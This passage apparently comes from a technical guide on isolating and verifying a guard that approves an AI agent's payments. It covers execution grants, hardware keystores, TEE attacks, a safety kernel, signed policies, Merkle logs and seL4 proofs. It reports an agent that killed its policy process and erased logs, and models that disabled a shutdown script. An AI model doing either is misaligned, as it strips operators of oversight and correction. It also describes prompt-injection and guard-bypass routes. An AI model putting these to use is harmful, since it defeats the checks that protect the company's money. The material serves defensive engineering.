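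The invoice guard already reserves money this way because it controls the running total. It cannot check a payment and move the money in a single step, because it does not control the bank's ledger. But it can restrict what happens between the check and the transfer by tying each approval to an exact payment order, limiting how long the approval lasts, and allowing it to be used only once.

### Execution grants

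An *execution grant* is a short-lived, single-use permission for one exactly described action. Grants are useful when a payment has to wait, or when the guard is two programs, one that decides and another, the *executor*, that holds the bank key. A guard that decides and immediately sends the order itself may not need one.

A grant identifies its action by a *hash*, a short value computed from the action's data. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns data of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing an order by one cent produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two orders with the same hash. The guard must hash the canonical form because "840" and "840.00" mean the same amount but have different hashes.

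*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the record of a decision from the grant, which is the permission to act on it. The record contains the hash of the action, the policy versions, the evidence and the time. A grant based on that record begins as "issued" and can change only once, to "consumed", "expired" or "revoked".

In one example, a treasury department asks for a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, to a recipient called Alice. The agent settles on 7,500 USDC, and the grant covers only that transfer. If someone changes the recipient to Bob, the hash no longer matches and the transfer fails. It also fails if the executor presents the grant too late.

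Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, also ran 100 trials of 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one request succeeded in each trial. A unique number on the grant would not guarantee this alone, because two executors with separate records could each accept the same number. The executors need one shared record of whether the grant has been used.

The test shows that the locking worked in a small prototype. The prototype kept its grants in one program's memory, and the protected effect was a test event inside that program. With a real bank, the effect happens on a different machine, which the lock does not cover.

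### One payment from proposal to bank order

Suppose the agent proposes to pay supplier 117 $840 for invoice 42. With a separate executor, the payment would go through these steps:

1. The guard converts the proposal to canonical form and adds the account number from the supplier list. The complete order reads: supplier 117, account ending 0093, 84,000 cents, US dollars, invoice 42.
2. In one indivisible step, the guard checks the policy, adds $840 to the day's total, marks invoice 42 as claimed and issues a grant. The grant contains the hash of the order, the versions of the policy and the supplier list, a unique reference number, and an expiry time five minutes away.
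3. The executor receives the order and the grant. It recomputes the hash from the order it is about to send, and stops if the two hashes differ.
4. The executor checks that the grant has not expired and that the policy and supplier list are still the same versions. In the same indivisible step, it changes the grant from "issued" to "consumed" and saves the change to disk.
5. The executor sends the order to the bank with the grant's reference number and records the reply.

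The executor must recompute the hash itself. If it accepted a hash supplied with the order, someone could attach the approved hash to a different order. The executor must also verify that the grant is genuine, since anyone can compute a hash. The guard can sign its grants or keep them in a store the agent cannot write to.

The builder has to choose which facts must stay the same until the executor acts. Wu and colleagues require the policy versions and all recorded evidence and context to match exactly. If the context included the day's total, any other payment would invalidate the grant, and at one payment every 72 seconds, about four would arrive within the five minutes. The total does not need to match, because the guard has already reserved the $840, but the supplier list does, because the operator may have removed supplier 117 in the meantime.

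A small gap remains between steps 4 and 5. The operator might remove the supplier a few milliseconds after the last check, and the order would still go out. The operator can accept this risk or ask the bank to apply its own list of permitted payees.

If a held payment is due to go out at 16:00, the guard should issue the grant at 16:00. A grant issued at 9:00 and valid for seven hours would have the same problem as an early decision.

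### When the bank does not answer

Suppose the executor sends the order for $840, waits 30 seconds and receives no reply. The order may have been lost on its way to the bank, the bank may still be processing it, or the bank may have paid and the reply may have been lost. The executor cannot distinguish these cases. If it treats the order as failed and sends a new one, the supplier may receive $1,680, but if it treats the order as paid, the supplier may receive nothing.

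A grant marked "consumed" means that the executor used its permission, but Wu and colleagues state that this does not prove that the transfer took place. The guard therefore needs a second record for the outcome, which can be "paid", "rejected" or "unknown". While the outcome is unknown, the $840 stays in the day's total, invoice 42 stays claimed, and the guard issues no other grant for that invoice.

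How the operator finds out depends on what the bank offers:

| What the bank offers | What to do |
|---|---|
| It recognises repeated reference numbers | Send the identical order again with the same reference. The bank pays at most once and reports the result. |
| It lets customers look up an order by reference | Ask for the status. "Paid" or "rejected" settles the matter, but "not found" may mean that the order has yet to arrive. |
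| Neither | Wait for the bank statement and let a clerk decide. |

The best option is a bank that recognizes repeated references, and the operator should ask about this when choosing one. The executor can then resend an order without a new grant, because the same reference cannot create a second payment. This protection lasts only as long as the bank keeps the reference, so the executor needs that time limit. If the bank keeps references for 24 hours, resending an order on the third day could pay the supplier twice.

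A lookup is more useful if each order has a deadline after which the bank will not execute it. Once the deadline has passed, "not found" means that the money did not move and will not move.

A crash can leave the same uncertainty. If the executor stops just after saving "consumed" to disk, it may or may not have sent the order, so after restarting it should treat the outcome as unknown. Because the executor saves the change before paying, as the guard does with the day's total, it pays each invoice at most once, though some invoices will wait until someone investigates. If one order in a thousand times out, 400 payments a day will produce about two such cases in a five-day week, which a clerk can handle.

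Effects that are harmless to repeat need less care. If the agent marks an invoice as paid and gets no reply, it can do so again.

The guard should tell the agent that the payment is pending. If the agent receives the message "failed", it may try another route, such as emailing a clerk to ask for a manual payment, so the clerk's payment screen should also show that the outcome for invoice 42 is unknown.

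### Committing before the agent reads anything

A grant ensures that the executor carries out the order the guard approved. It does not ensure that the operator wanted that order, because an invoice may have misled the agent into proposing it. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) addresses this by fixing the action before the agent reads any outside text.

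One study covers agents that sign documents and code with a key in a hardware keystore, which signs data without revealing the key. The keystore prevents theft of the key, but it will sign any file that arrives through a valid session, including one that an attacker persuaded the agent to submit. So before the agent starts, the operator computes the SHA-256 hash of the intended document and registers it with the guard. The agent has no tool for changing the registered hash. If it later submits a different document, the hashes differ and the guard refuses the request in under a millisecond.

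Sambrook and Sovio tested three language models that tend to follow planted instructions. Of 144 attacks, 18.1% succeeded without the guard's checks and none succeeded with them. A quarter of the attacks tried to steal the key, and they failed because there was no key file to read. The others tried to get the wrong document signed, and they had to fail if the program worked correctly, because a different document has a different hash. The result is therefore good evidence that the prototype works as designed, and the design depends on the strength of the hash.

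The method requires the operator to know the document in advance. An operator can register the hash of an exact program change they have already approved, but not the hash of a fix for a bug that an agent has yet to find. In that case, the guard prompts a person to approve the signature.

A language model also judges each signing request. It received the file's name but not its contents, so an attacker could easily fool it by choosing a convincing name. When the user had asked for a signature on contract.txt and the attacker substituted appendix_b.txt, the model blocked every attack. When the attacker named the substitute contract_v2_final_approved.txt, the model blocked none in 60 trials.

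Protection therefore depends on human approval when there is no registered hash, and the experiments do not measure how well people judge these requests. In the attack runs, nobody answered the request for approval, so the guard refused when the request timed out. In the harmless runs, the test program approved the request automatically. Real approvers will sometimes approve an attack or reject harmless work.

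Sambrook and Sovio suggest that the same principle could apply to payments, with the operator committing the amount and recipient before an agent reads the invoice. They did not test this, but the purchase-order rule has much the same effect, because staff record the supplier and amount before any invoice arrives.

When a bill's amount isn't known in advance, as with electricity, the operator might commit to the supplier and a range of $500 to $900 a month. A fraudulent invoice could then inflate a $500 bill by up to $400 but could not redirect the money to another company.

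### When approvers see the wrong transaction

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Several people had to approve transfers from the wallet involved, but the attackers had tampered with the software that displayed the transaction to them. The approvers saw a routine transfer and signed a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

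Binding the approval to the action did not prevent the theft, because the signatures were valid for the transaction that went through. Likewise, a hash helps a human approver only if a trustworthy program computes it from the same data that appears on the screen.

If the invoice company wants a person to approve large payments, the guard should generate the approval page from the canonical order, showing the supplier's name from the list, the account number and the amount. The page should not rely on the agent's summary, which might read "monthly courier bill, as usual" whatever the order contained. The approver needs to open the page on a machine that the agent cannot alter. For the largest payments, a separate device with a small screen could display the order and sign it.

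The guard should also apply its fixed rules after a person has approved the action. The Bybit approvers thought they were moving money, but they signed a change to the wallet itself. A guard that allows only payments to listed accounts would block such a change, however many people had signed it.

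## Isolating the guard from the system it guards

An attacker who can't get a payment past the guard's rules may try to change the rules. In 2017, attackers broke into the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them using malware now known as Triton. These controllers are small computers that shut equipment down in dangerous conditions, such as when the pressure gets too high. Some of them detected a fault and shut the plant down, which exposed the attack. The controllers' only function was to protect the plant, so the attackers had no reason to target them except to remove that protection.

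An agent may attack its guard without anyone telling it to. Jozu, a company that sells guards, says that when a policy blocked an agent's task during the company's own tests, the agent shut down the process that enforced the policy, carried on and erased the logs (Help Net Security, *Jozu Agent Guard targets AI agents that evade controls*). The claim comes from a product announcement that does not name the model, so it is weak evidence. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) cites better evidence from Palisade Research. In its experiments, leading models disabled a script meant to shut them down, in some trials despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

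### What has to be out of reach

The agent must be unable to change any of these parts of the guard:

| Part | What the agent could do by changing it |
|---|---|
| Code | Remove the comparison with $10,000 |
| Memory | Alter an amount after the guard has checked it |
| Policy | Raise the daily limit |
| Recorded state | Set the day's total back to zero |
| Keys | Replace the key that verifies policy files with its own |
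| Logs | Erase the record of a payment |
| Start-up sequence | Start a different program in the guard's place |
| Update channel | Install a "new version" that allows everything |

The agent must also be unable to read the guard's secret keys, though it may read the policy.

The start-up sequence and the update channel are easy to overlook because they lie outside the running program. If the agent can edit the list of programs that the machine starts, it can remove the guard from the list and run without it after the next restart.

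### Choosing a boundary

Builders can put several kinds of boundary between the agent and the guard. The table lists them from weak and cheap to strong and expensive, but only roughly, because a hardware security module protects only keys, and if a separate machine sits in someone else's building, that person can tamper with it.

| Boundary | What it stops | What it still trusts | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
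| Protection keys in one process | Access to the guard's memory | Processor, operating system, program loader | Inspecting all code the process runs |
| Separate process | The same, and changes to the guard's files if it has its own user account | Processor, operating system | Permissions and patches |
| Virtual machine | An agent that has taken over its own operating system | Processor, hypervisor, the host's administrators | A second operating system |
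| Separation kernel | The same, and any communication outside the listed channels | Processor, the kernel, its configuration | Specialist staff and compatible hardware |
| Trusted execution environment | A hostile operating system or administrator on the host | The processor's maker, its firmware, anyone who can touch the machine | Firmware updates and checks of the processor's reports |
| Hardware security module | Copying of keys | The module's maker and every program allowed to use it | Spare modules and key backups |
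| Separate machine | Attacks through shared memory or a shared operating system | The guard machine's software and administrators | Another machine to patch and lock away |

For the invoice agent, delay hardly matters. If each check took 10 milliseconds, 400 checks would add four seconds to the day's work. The operator can therefore choose a boundary based on how strong it is and how much maintenance it needs.

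Delay matters much more when a program calls its guard 100,000 times a second. *ERIM* (Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues, 2018) describes a boundary for such programs that keeps the trusted and untrusted parts in one process. Some Intel processors can tag each page of memory with one of 16 *protection keys*, and a register holds the permissions for each key. While untrusted code runs, the register blocks access to the guard's pages. A short piece of code called a call gate unblocks them, jumps to one of the guard's entry points, and blocks them again when the guard finishes.

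Any code in the process can write to the register, so ERIM scans code before letting it run and rejects any instruction that could open the guard's memory without passing through a gate. The scan must also find instructions that form by accident when the end of one instruction and the start of the next combine into a third.

Changing the register takes 11 to 260 processor cycles, so 100,000 changes a second use at most 1% of a 2.6 GHz processor's time. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues also used ERIM to protect the encryption keys of a busy web server. This reduced the server's throughput by at most 4.8%, compared with up to 65% for a method that switched through the operating system and up to 14.4% for one that used virtualization hardware.

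ERIM's basic design protects only memory. Unless the builder also restricts the process's calls to the operating system, untrusted code can delete the guard's files. The design also does not address side channels, which leak information through signals such as timing. These are large gaps for an agent that can run commands, and the invoice company would save only a few seconds a day by accepting them.

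If the guard runs in its own process, the operating system isolates its memory, and switching between processes takes very little time. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues cite about one microsecond for a lightweight version. But a separate process clearly isn't enough, because on most systems a program can stop any other program running under the same user account and edit its files. The agent in Jozu's story reportedly stopped a process. The guard therefore also needs its own user account.

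If a flaw in the operating system lets the agent become administrator, running the guard under a separate user account no longer protects it. The agent should therefore run inside a virtual machine, with the guard outside it or in another one. To reach the guard, the agent would then also have to break the hypervisor, the program that divides one computer into several virtual ones. Putting the guard in a virtual machine and the agent on the host would not protect the guard, because whoever controls the host can usually read and change every virtual machine on it.

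A *separation kernel*, an idea John Rushby introduced in 1981, divides a computer into compartments that behave like separate machines joined by a fixed set of wires. It does less than an ordinary hypervisor and is much easier to analyse. Aircraft makers use a variant to run several systems on one processor. The invoice company would need two compartments and one channel for proposals. The US National Security Agency published requirements for these kernels in 2007 but withdrew them four years later, on the grounds that meeting them did not show that a larger product built on the kernel was secure. For example, even a perfect kernel could not stop the agent from bypassing the guard if the agent's compartment contained a bank key.

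A hardware security module is a keystore like the one that Sambrook and Sovio tested. It protects keys from theft but not from misuse, so it complements a guard and cannot replace one. Some security hardware is slow. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) cites a measurement of about 550 milliseconds for one signed report from a TPM, a security chip found in many computers. Even that delay would add less than four minutes to the invoice agent's day.

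A guard on a separate machine shares no memory, processor or operating system with the agent. If the guard accepts only proposals over the network, the agent has very little to attack. But the two machines may still share an administrator's password or an update server. The safety controllers in the Triton attack were separate machines, and the attackers reached them through the plant's network. For the invoice company, a small separate machine with its own administrator login seems the best choice, and a virtual machine in a separate cloud account is a reasonable substitute.

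### Trusted execution environments

In a *trusted execution environment*, the processor encrypts a program's memory and keeps other software out, including the host's operating system. It also produces an *attestation*, a signed report that identifies the code it loaded. The main current versions for servers are Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. An operator could use one to run a guard on a rented server without trusting the cloud company's software.

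According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's hardware isolation, users still have to trust AMD, its firmware and the cryptography, as well as whoever hosts the machine not to attack the hardware. Attestation also shows only which code the processor loaded, not whether that code is correct, so a guard that wrongly accepts payments of minus $9,000 would still pass.

The slowdown from this isolation depends on the workload. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) measured an average slowdown of 0.77% from SEV-SNP on one workload, while *Query Cost Model Calibration in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) found that one database query took 2.25 times as many processor cycles. On Intel's equivalents, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured slowdowns of roughly 5% to 11% for language models. Any of these slowdowns would barely affect a guard that compares a few numbers.

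The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack that researchers disclosed in September 2026. It requires control of the server's software, brief physical access to the machine and a device that costs less than $200 to build. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP encrypt memory but don't check that it holds the latest value, so the attack can make the processor accept old data as current. The invoice guard could then read the day's total as $0 after it has already allowed $50,000.

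AMD and Intel do not promise to stop physical attacks. When researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an earlier attack on server memory, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigation because such attacks were out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also called them out of scope. Sakurai argues that a real fix requires new encryption hardware inside the processor, and that waiting for it is unrealistic as of 2026.

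Other attacks need no physical access, only privileged control of the host:

- StackWarp let a host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine on AMD processors. AMD released its main fixes in 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).
- Fabricked let a host read and change protected memory and forge attestations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD has issued firmware updates.
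- Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which let them forge attestations for any firmware version.
- *SKYFALL*, the website of another research team, describes a leak of data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors.

A genuine attestation report may also come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a study, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, that tested seven ways of tying a report to a network connection. None stopped an attacker from relaying a trusted server's report while the user's data went to a compromised machine.

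Sakurai, who works for a security company, proposes that organisations sign certificates for the identification numbers of their own processors, so that a user can check whose machine produced a report. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. The proposal assumes that the organisation keeps attackers away from its machines, so the guard's safety again depends partly on physical security.

The invoice agent can't plug a device into a server, so physical attacks matter mainly when the guard runs on a machine whose owner has a reason to defeat it. In that case, a trusted execution environment is not enough protection today. It is still a useful second layer on a host that the operator keeps patched, because an agent that took over the operating system would also need a working attack on the processor to tamper with the guard.

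### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel's Unfireable Safety Kernel is a guard that runs as a separate process. Its makers work for ARYA Labs, the company that produces it, and have published the code. They require four properties of a guard:

- **Process separation.** The agent can call the guard but cannot write to its code, settings, decision logic or stored state.
- **Enforcement on the only path.** Every consequential action passes the guard before it takes effect, and the agent has no other route.
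- **Failing closed.** The system refuses an action if the guard is unreachable, reports an error or sends a reply whose signature does not verify. If the guard is missing at start-up, the agent does not start.
- **Signed evidence.** Every allowed action leaves an entry in a log that outsiders can check, under a signing key that the guard does not hold.

Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that these ideas are old and say their contribution is combining them. The list covers Anderson's requirements that a guard be tamperproof and always invoked, but not his requirement that it be small enough to analyse.

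A request goes through four checkpoints, which the paper calls seams. The web server in front of the application checks each request with the kernel, which catches requests that would otherwise bypass the application. Middleware, a layer of code inside the application, checks each request before the application acts on it. A hook checks again at each tool call. Finally, the client library that contacts the kernel stops if the kernel has been failing or unreachable. An action goes ahead only if all four checkpoints permit it. A check at build time rejects any installation that lacks a checkpoint, and a background program looks for actions that bypassed them.

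This arrangement protects well against careless wiring but less well against a hostile agent, because the middleware, the hook and the client library appear to run in or beside the application. An agent that controlled that process might get around all three. The checkpoints also rely on the same kernel, so any action the kernel wrongly allows gets through all of them, as Dobrin and Chmiel point out. Whether the checkpoints are the "only path" depends on how the operator sets up the network and the credentials.

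The rule "no kernel, no agent" removes one reason to attack the guard. The service manager, which starts and stops programs on the machine, starts the agent only if the kernel is reachable. If the kernel is later unreachable for longer than a set time, the agent can no longer take consequential actions. An agent that killed the guard would therefore lose its ability to act, unless it could also edit the service manager's settings.

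Dobrin and Chmiel support the fail-closed rule with two proofs. One uses Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, to prove a statement about a simplified model of the system:

(gate passes and configuration fails closed) ⟹ (kernel allowed the action and no communication error occurred)

The other proof uses Kani, a tool that checks Rust code for every possible input. It covers the function that decides whether the client library may contact the kernel after earlier failures. That function takes one of three states and two yes-or-no values, so it has 12 possible inputs, and the makers also test all of them with an ordinary program. The proof is valuable because it applies to the real code, but it covers only a small part of that code. The makers tested the signatures, the log and the policy decisions but did not prove them correct.

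ARYA Labs ran the main test on a copy of its self-improving AI system, which proposes changes to its own components. The company built an adversary that tried to rewrite the protected core, including the policy and the kernel itself, and mixed these attempts with harmless changes. Of 1,000 changes, the kernel refused all 704 that targeted the core and allowed the other 296. With the operator's kill switch on, it refused another 300 changes, 91 of them harmless. In a separate campaign of 6,240 authorization requests, including forged approvals and replayed permissions, none got past the kernel. The compiled program handled 6,038 of those requests over a network connection, and the rest ran in simpler setups.

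These are a company's tests of its own product against an adversary it built, and no outside team has tried to break the kernel. The company ran the main test inside a larger system, so outsiders can't repeat it from the published code. The kernel gave the same reason for all 704 refusals, that changes to the core need a signed approval, so they are closer to repeated tests of one rule than to a range of different attacks. The company also assumed without testing that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key or change the settings of the process that holds the policy. The results are good evidence that the rule works when the isolation holds, but much weaker evidence on whether a capable agent could break the isolation.

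The makers' move from Python to Rust shows that tests can miss differences between versions. The two versions gave identical answers to 1,000 prepared requests, but after the release, the first full daily comparison on the live system showed nine differences that a smaller sample had missed.

With 20 requests at once, 99% of answers arrived within about 497 milliseconds. On the company's production machine, the kernel passed a test with a 10-millisecond limit. Different loads and hardware probably explain the gap, and performance under sustained heavy load is still unknown. The upkeep is considerable for a small company, which would have to run the kernel, the policy process, the log service and the background checker, and manage their keys.

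### Who may change the policy

The operator has to add suppliers and adjust limits, and an attacker could use the same route. The Unfireable Safety Kernel fixes its list of entry points at compile time, so an agent cannot register a new kind of action while the kernel runs. A separate process holds the rules that have to change and accepts limited changes from authorised callers. An empty list of patterns allows everything for that path, which seems an unwise default, though the kernel treats setting an empty list as a privileged operation. In the invoice guard, an empty supplier list should block all payments.

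Issuing the policy in signed versions is a safer way to change it. Each version is one file containing a version number, the complete rules and the date they take effect. The operator signs the file with a private key kept off both the agent's machine and the guard's. The guard holds only the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. The guard checks the signature, loads the whole file or none of it, and logs the version number. Updates to the guard's own code should follow the same procedure.

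Anyone who holds the only signing key can sign anything. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that their kernel can reveal such misuse to outsiders but cannot prevent it, and their scheme for approval by several people is still a prototype. The invoice company could give keys to three members of staff and require any two to sign. As the Bybit theft showed, each signer needs a trustworthy display, which here would list the differences from the current version.

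Changes that only tighten the policy should need one signature. A clerk who discovers at 18:00 that supplier 117 is fraudulent should be able to remove it without waiting for a colleague. Adding the supplier back takes two signatures, and so does changing a supplier's bank account, which is as risky as adding a new supplier.

Signatures alone don't prevent *rollback*, in which an old version of the policy is reinstalled. Suppose version 41 allowed payments of $25,000 while the company was buying machinery, and version 42 restored the $10,000 limit. Version 41 still has valid signatures, so an attacker who can deliver files to the guard could deliver it again. The guard should store the highest version number it has accepted and reject any lower version. If the operator wants the old rules back, the staff sign them again as version 43.

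Restoring the guard's disk from last night's backup would bring back the old version number and an old daily total. Some security chips contain a counter that can only go up, and the guard can compare its version number with that counter. After any restore, the guard should refuse payments until staff have rebuilt the total from the bank's list of orders. Rollback protection can also depend on a single secret. AMD derives its attestation-signing key from the firmware version so that old firmware cannot pass as new, but Shen and Qin defeated this by extracting the root secret.

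The operator also needs a way to handle emergencies. Suppose a supplier threatens on Friday evening to stop deliveries unless the company pays $9,000 at once, but the company has already reached its $50,000 daily limit. If the guard has no way to allow the payment, somebody will probably keep a spare bank key in a drawer to get around the guard. An emergency override should permit one exact payment to a listed account, expire within an hour and require two signatures. The guard should record who signed and why, and notify someone who did not sign. It should never offer a switch that turns off all the checks, because people forget to turn the checks back on.

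In the Triton attack, the safety controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. If the invoice guard needs a maintenance mode for updates, the mode should end automatically after perhaps 15 minutes. Any one person should be able to stop all payments without giving a reason.

### Logs that outsiders can verify

An auditor who reads the guard's log has to trust whoever keeps it. If the guard signs each entry, nobody without its key can forge one, but someone who controls the machine can still delete entries. An outsider needs a way to detect forged and deleted entries.

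The usual method is a *Merkle tree*. The log keeper hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the *root*, remains. If anyone changes, removes or reorders an entry, the root changes. Certificate Transparency, the public system that records the certificates websites use to prove their identity, works this way. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same method to agents' actions in a program called PunkGo.

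To prove that a payment is in the log, the keeper supplies the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The auditor combines these with the payment's hash and compares the result with the root, without reading any other payment. A tree of 10,000 entries has 14 levels, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so the proof takes 14 × 32 = 448 bytes, the size Zhang reports. The invoice guard would reach 10,000 payments in 25 days. After a year it would have 146,000, and a proof would take 576 bytes. Each entry should include a random number, or someone could guess a supplier and an amount and test the guess against a hash.

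A *consistency proof* shows that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. The auditor only has to keep yesterday's root. PunkGo adds a median delay of less than 1.3 milliseconds per action and handles about 400 actions a second, as many as the invoice agent takes in a day.

Zhang's design does not protect against someone with full control of the host, who could stop the program, rewrite the history and build a new tree. The new tree would look valid to anyone who had never received an earlier root. The guard should send each day's root to someone outside the company, such as its accountant, before anyone has a reason to change the log. If two outsiders receive roots, they should compare them, because a dishonest log keeper could maintain a separate version of the log for each.

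In the Unfireable Safety Kernel, the operator's key also signs the chain of entries, so a compromised guard cannot produce a valid history alone. Anyone with the policy, the request and the operator's public key can recompute a decision and compare it with the entry. This check detects a bad payment only after the guard has allowed it, and the auditor still needs the bank statement to find payments that never entered the log. The invoice guard should also log refusals, since a run of strange proposals may be the first sign that the agent is trying to get around the guard.

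## Keeping the guard small and checking that it is correct

Isolation stops the agent from changing the guard, but the agent can still exploit mistakes already in the guard. For example, a guard that wrongly accepts a payment of minus $9,000 will still accept it when running on a separate machine. The builder has to find such mistakes before the agent does, which is much easier when there is little code to search.

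A common rule of thumb is one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, applies it to mainstream operating systems, which have tens of millions of lines, and concludes that they contain thousands of faults even if code has improved over the past 20 years. By the same rule, a guard of 500 lines would have about one bug. Two people can read and debate every line of a guard that size in a day, which is impossible for an operating system.

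The work of proving code correct grows even faster than the work of reading it. Heiser reports that it grows with the square of the size of the specification, the precise statement of what the code should do. Splitting a program into separate parts can reduce this work. If a specification of size *n* divides into *k* equal parts, the work falls from *n*² to *k*(*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*, so four parts would take a quarter of the work. Heiser calls this estimate highly optimistic, because the four specifications together would almost certainly be longer than the original.

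### Counting the trusted computing base

A guard's own line count can greatly understate how much code it relies on. Cedar's rule for combining policies takes two lines. It allows a request if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. But according to *How We Built Cedar*, the production code that evaluates policies and combines the results has 4,877 lines, and the parser, which turns the text of a policy into data, has another 4,114. A builder who uses Cedar to avoid writing a page of payment rules therefore adds about 9,000 lines to the trusted computing base.

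To decide whether a part belongs in the count, the builder can ask whether a forbidden payment could go out if that part misbehaved in the worst possible way. The compiler belongs in the count because a faulty one could drop the comparison with $10,000. A program that can only display the log could not cause a forbidden payment, so the builder can leave it out. The builder can also leave out network software if the guard encrypts its orders so that the bank rejects any altered or repeated message, because faulty network software could then delay or lose a payment but not redirect it.

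Suppose the payment guard has 500 lines. The builder could put it inside the agent framework (the software that runs the agent), in its own process on a general-purpose operating system such as Linux, or in its own process on seL4. seL4 is a *microkernel*, an operating system kernel that does as little as possible with full control of the hardware and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary processes. The figures for existing software come from Heiser:

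| Part | Inside the agent framework | Process on a general-purpose system | Process on seL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard itself | 500 lines | 500 lines | 500 lines |
| The agent, its framework and their libraries | All of them | None | None |
| Compiler or interpreter | Whatever the framework uses | Hundreds of thousands (the C compiler GCC) | Hundreds of thousands (GCC) |
| Operating system | Tens of millions | Tens of millions | 10,000 to 12,000 |
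| Ethernet driver | Part of the operating system | Part of the operating system | 569, unless hardware keeps the network card out of other programs' memory |
| Encryption, storage and clock | Extra | Extra | Extra |

Adding up the first build is pointless because, as with any built-in filter, the count includes the agent itself.

Moving the guard to its own process removes the agent from the code the guard depends on, but tens of millions of lines remain. That number somewhat overstates the danger because a machine loads only the drivers it needs. It also includes code that could be wrong but that the agent can't reach, and the agent can reach very little of a guard on a separate machine.

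On seL4, the compiler becomes the largest item. The agent never supplies the compiler's input, so a compiler fault could do harm only by accident. This can happen, as release notes from seL4 (2026) mention a fix for a version of GCC that had translated one seL4 operation wrongly on RISC-V processors.

seL4 is hard to use because it comes with no file system, network software or drivers. Heiser, who leads research on it, says that most successful products so far came from companies that worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of their university. LionsOS, a newer system built on seL4, supplies many of the missing parts, mostly in components of fewer than 500 lines. For the invoice company, an ordinary operating system on a separate machine is still the more sensible choice. A bank that guards the payments of thousands of companies might well decide otherwise.

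### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 shows what it takes to prove a small but realistic program correct. Its developers wrote a specification of what each kernel operation should do and a working prototype in Haskell, a programming language that suits this kind of proof. Software translated the prototype into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that checks every step of a proof. The developers then rewrote the kernel by hand in C. They proved that the C code does only what the prototype's design allows, and that this design does only what the specification allows.

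Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) explain in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* why they did not ship the Haskell version of their kernel. Haskell programs need a large body of supporting code at run time, which is much bigger than the kernel itself and hard to verify. A guard written in Python would have the same problem, because the Python interpreter would be far larger than the payment rules.

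When the seL4 developers finished the main proof in 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Heiser says the proof took 11 person-years, not counting the reusable tools. The whole project, including design and new research, took about 25 person-years.

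*A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that the developers found 16 bugs in the C code during testing and then 144 more during verification. The total of 160 is about 18 per 1,000 lines, far more than the rule of thumb suggests, but the rule describes finished software and this code was still in development.

A small guard should be much cheaper to verify than seL4. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on LionsOS, gives the cost of seL4 as $350 per line, which would come to $175,000 for 500 lines. If the specification shrank in proportion to the code, and effort grew with the square of the specification's size, 500 lines would take about two weeks. A first attempt would probably be closer to the higher estimate, because people have to learn the tools. Kit, a kernel with about 300 lines of machine language, is an encouraging precedent.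 *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) describes it as the first kernel whose program anyone verified directly.

Later proofs show that seL4's specification has useful properties. The most important for a guard that shares a machine with the agent is integrity, which means that a program cannot change another's data without permission. Other later proofs show that the kernel's machine code matches its C code. On supported processors, developers therefore no longer have to trust the compiler for the kernel, although they still have to trust it for the guard's own 500 lines.

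All of this rests on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists:

- The hardware works as described, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of assembly code are correct, including the code that manages the processor's caches.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code bring the kernel into a correct initial state.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as network cards, do not overwrite the kernel. Their drivers need verification too, or hardware that confines the device.
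- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the hardware model includes every channel. The developers know that it does not include timing.

The proofs also apply only to certain configurations. Heiser notes that they cover a kernel running on one processor core, and most servers have many.

Recent faults have appeared where these lists would lead one to expect them. The July 2026 release fixed a bug on 32-bit Arm processors that let some programs crash the whole system. It also affected verified versions, because it was in the cache code, which the proof assumes is correct. Another bug, on Intel-type processors, let a hostile virtual machine run its own code inside the kernel with help from the program managing it. No proof covered that configuration, but an operator might well choose it to confine an agent on a rented server.

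The seL4 project says that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009, while every kind of unverified code in the kernel has had small defects. This is the developers' own account, but research on another verified program supports it. Researchers spent about six processor-years testing CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof, on random programs and could not make its latest version produce wrong code, though they found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

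### Agenra: a verified core for an agent's permissions

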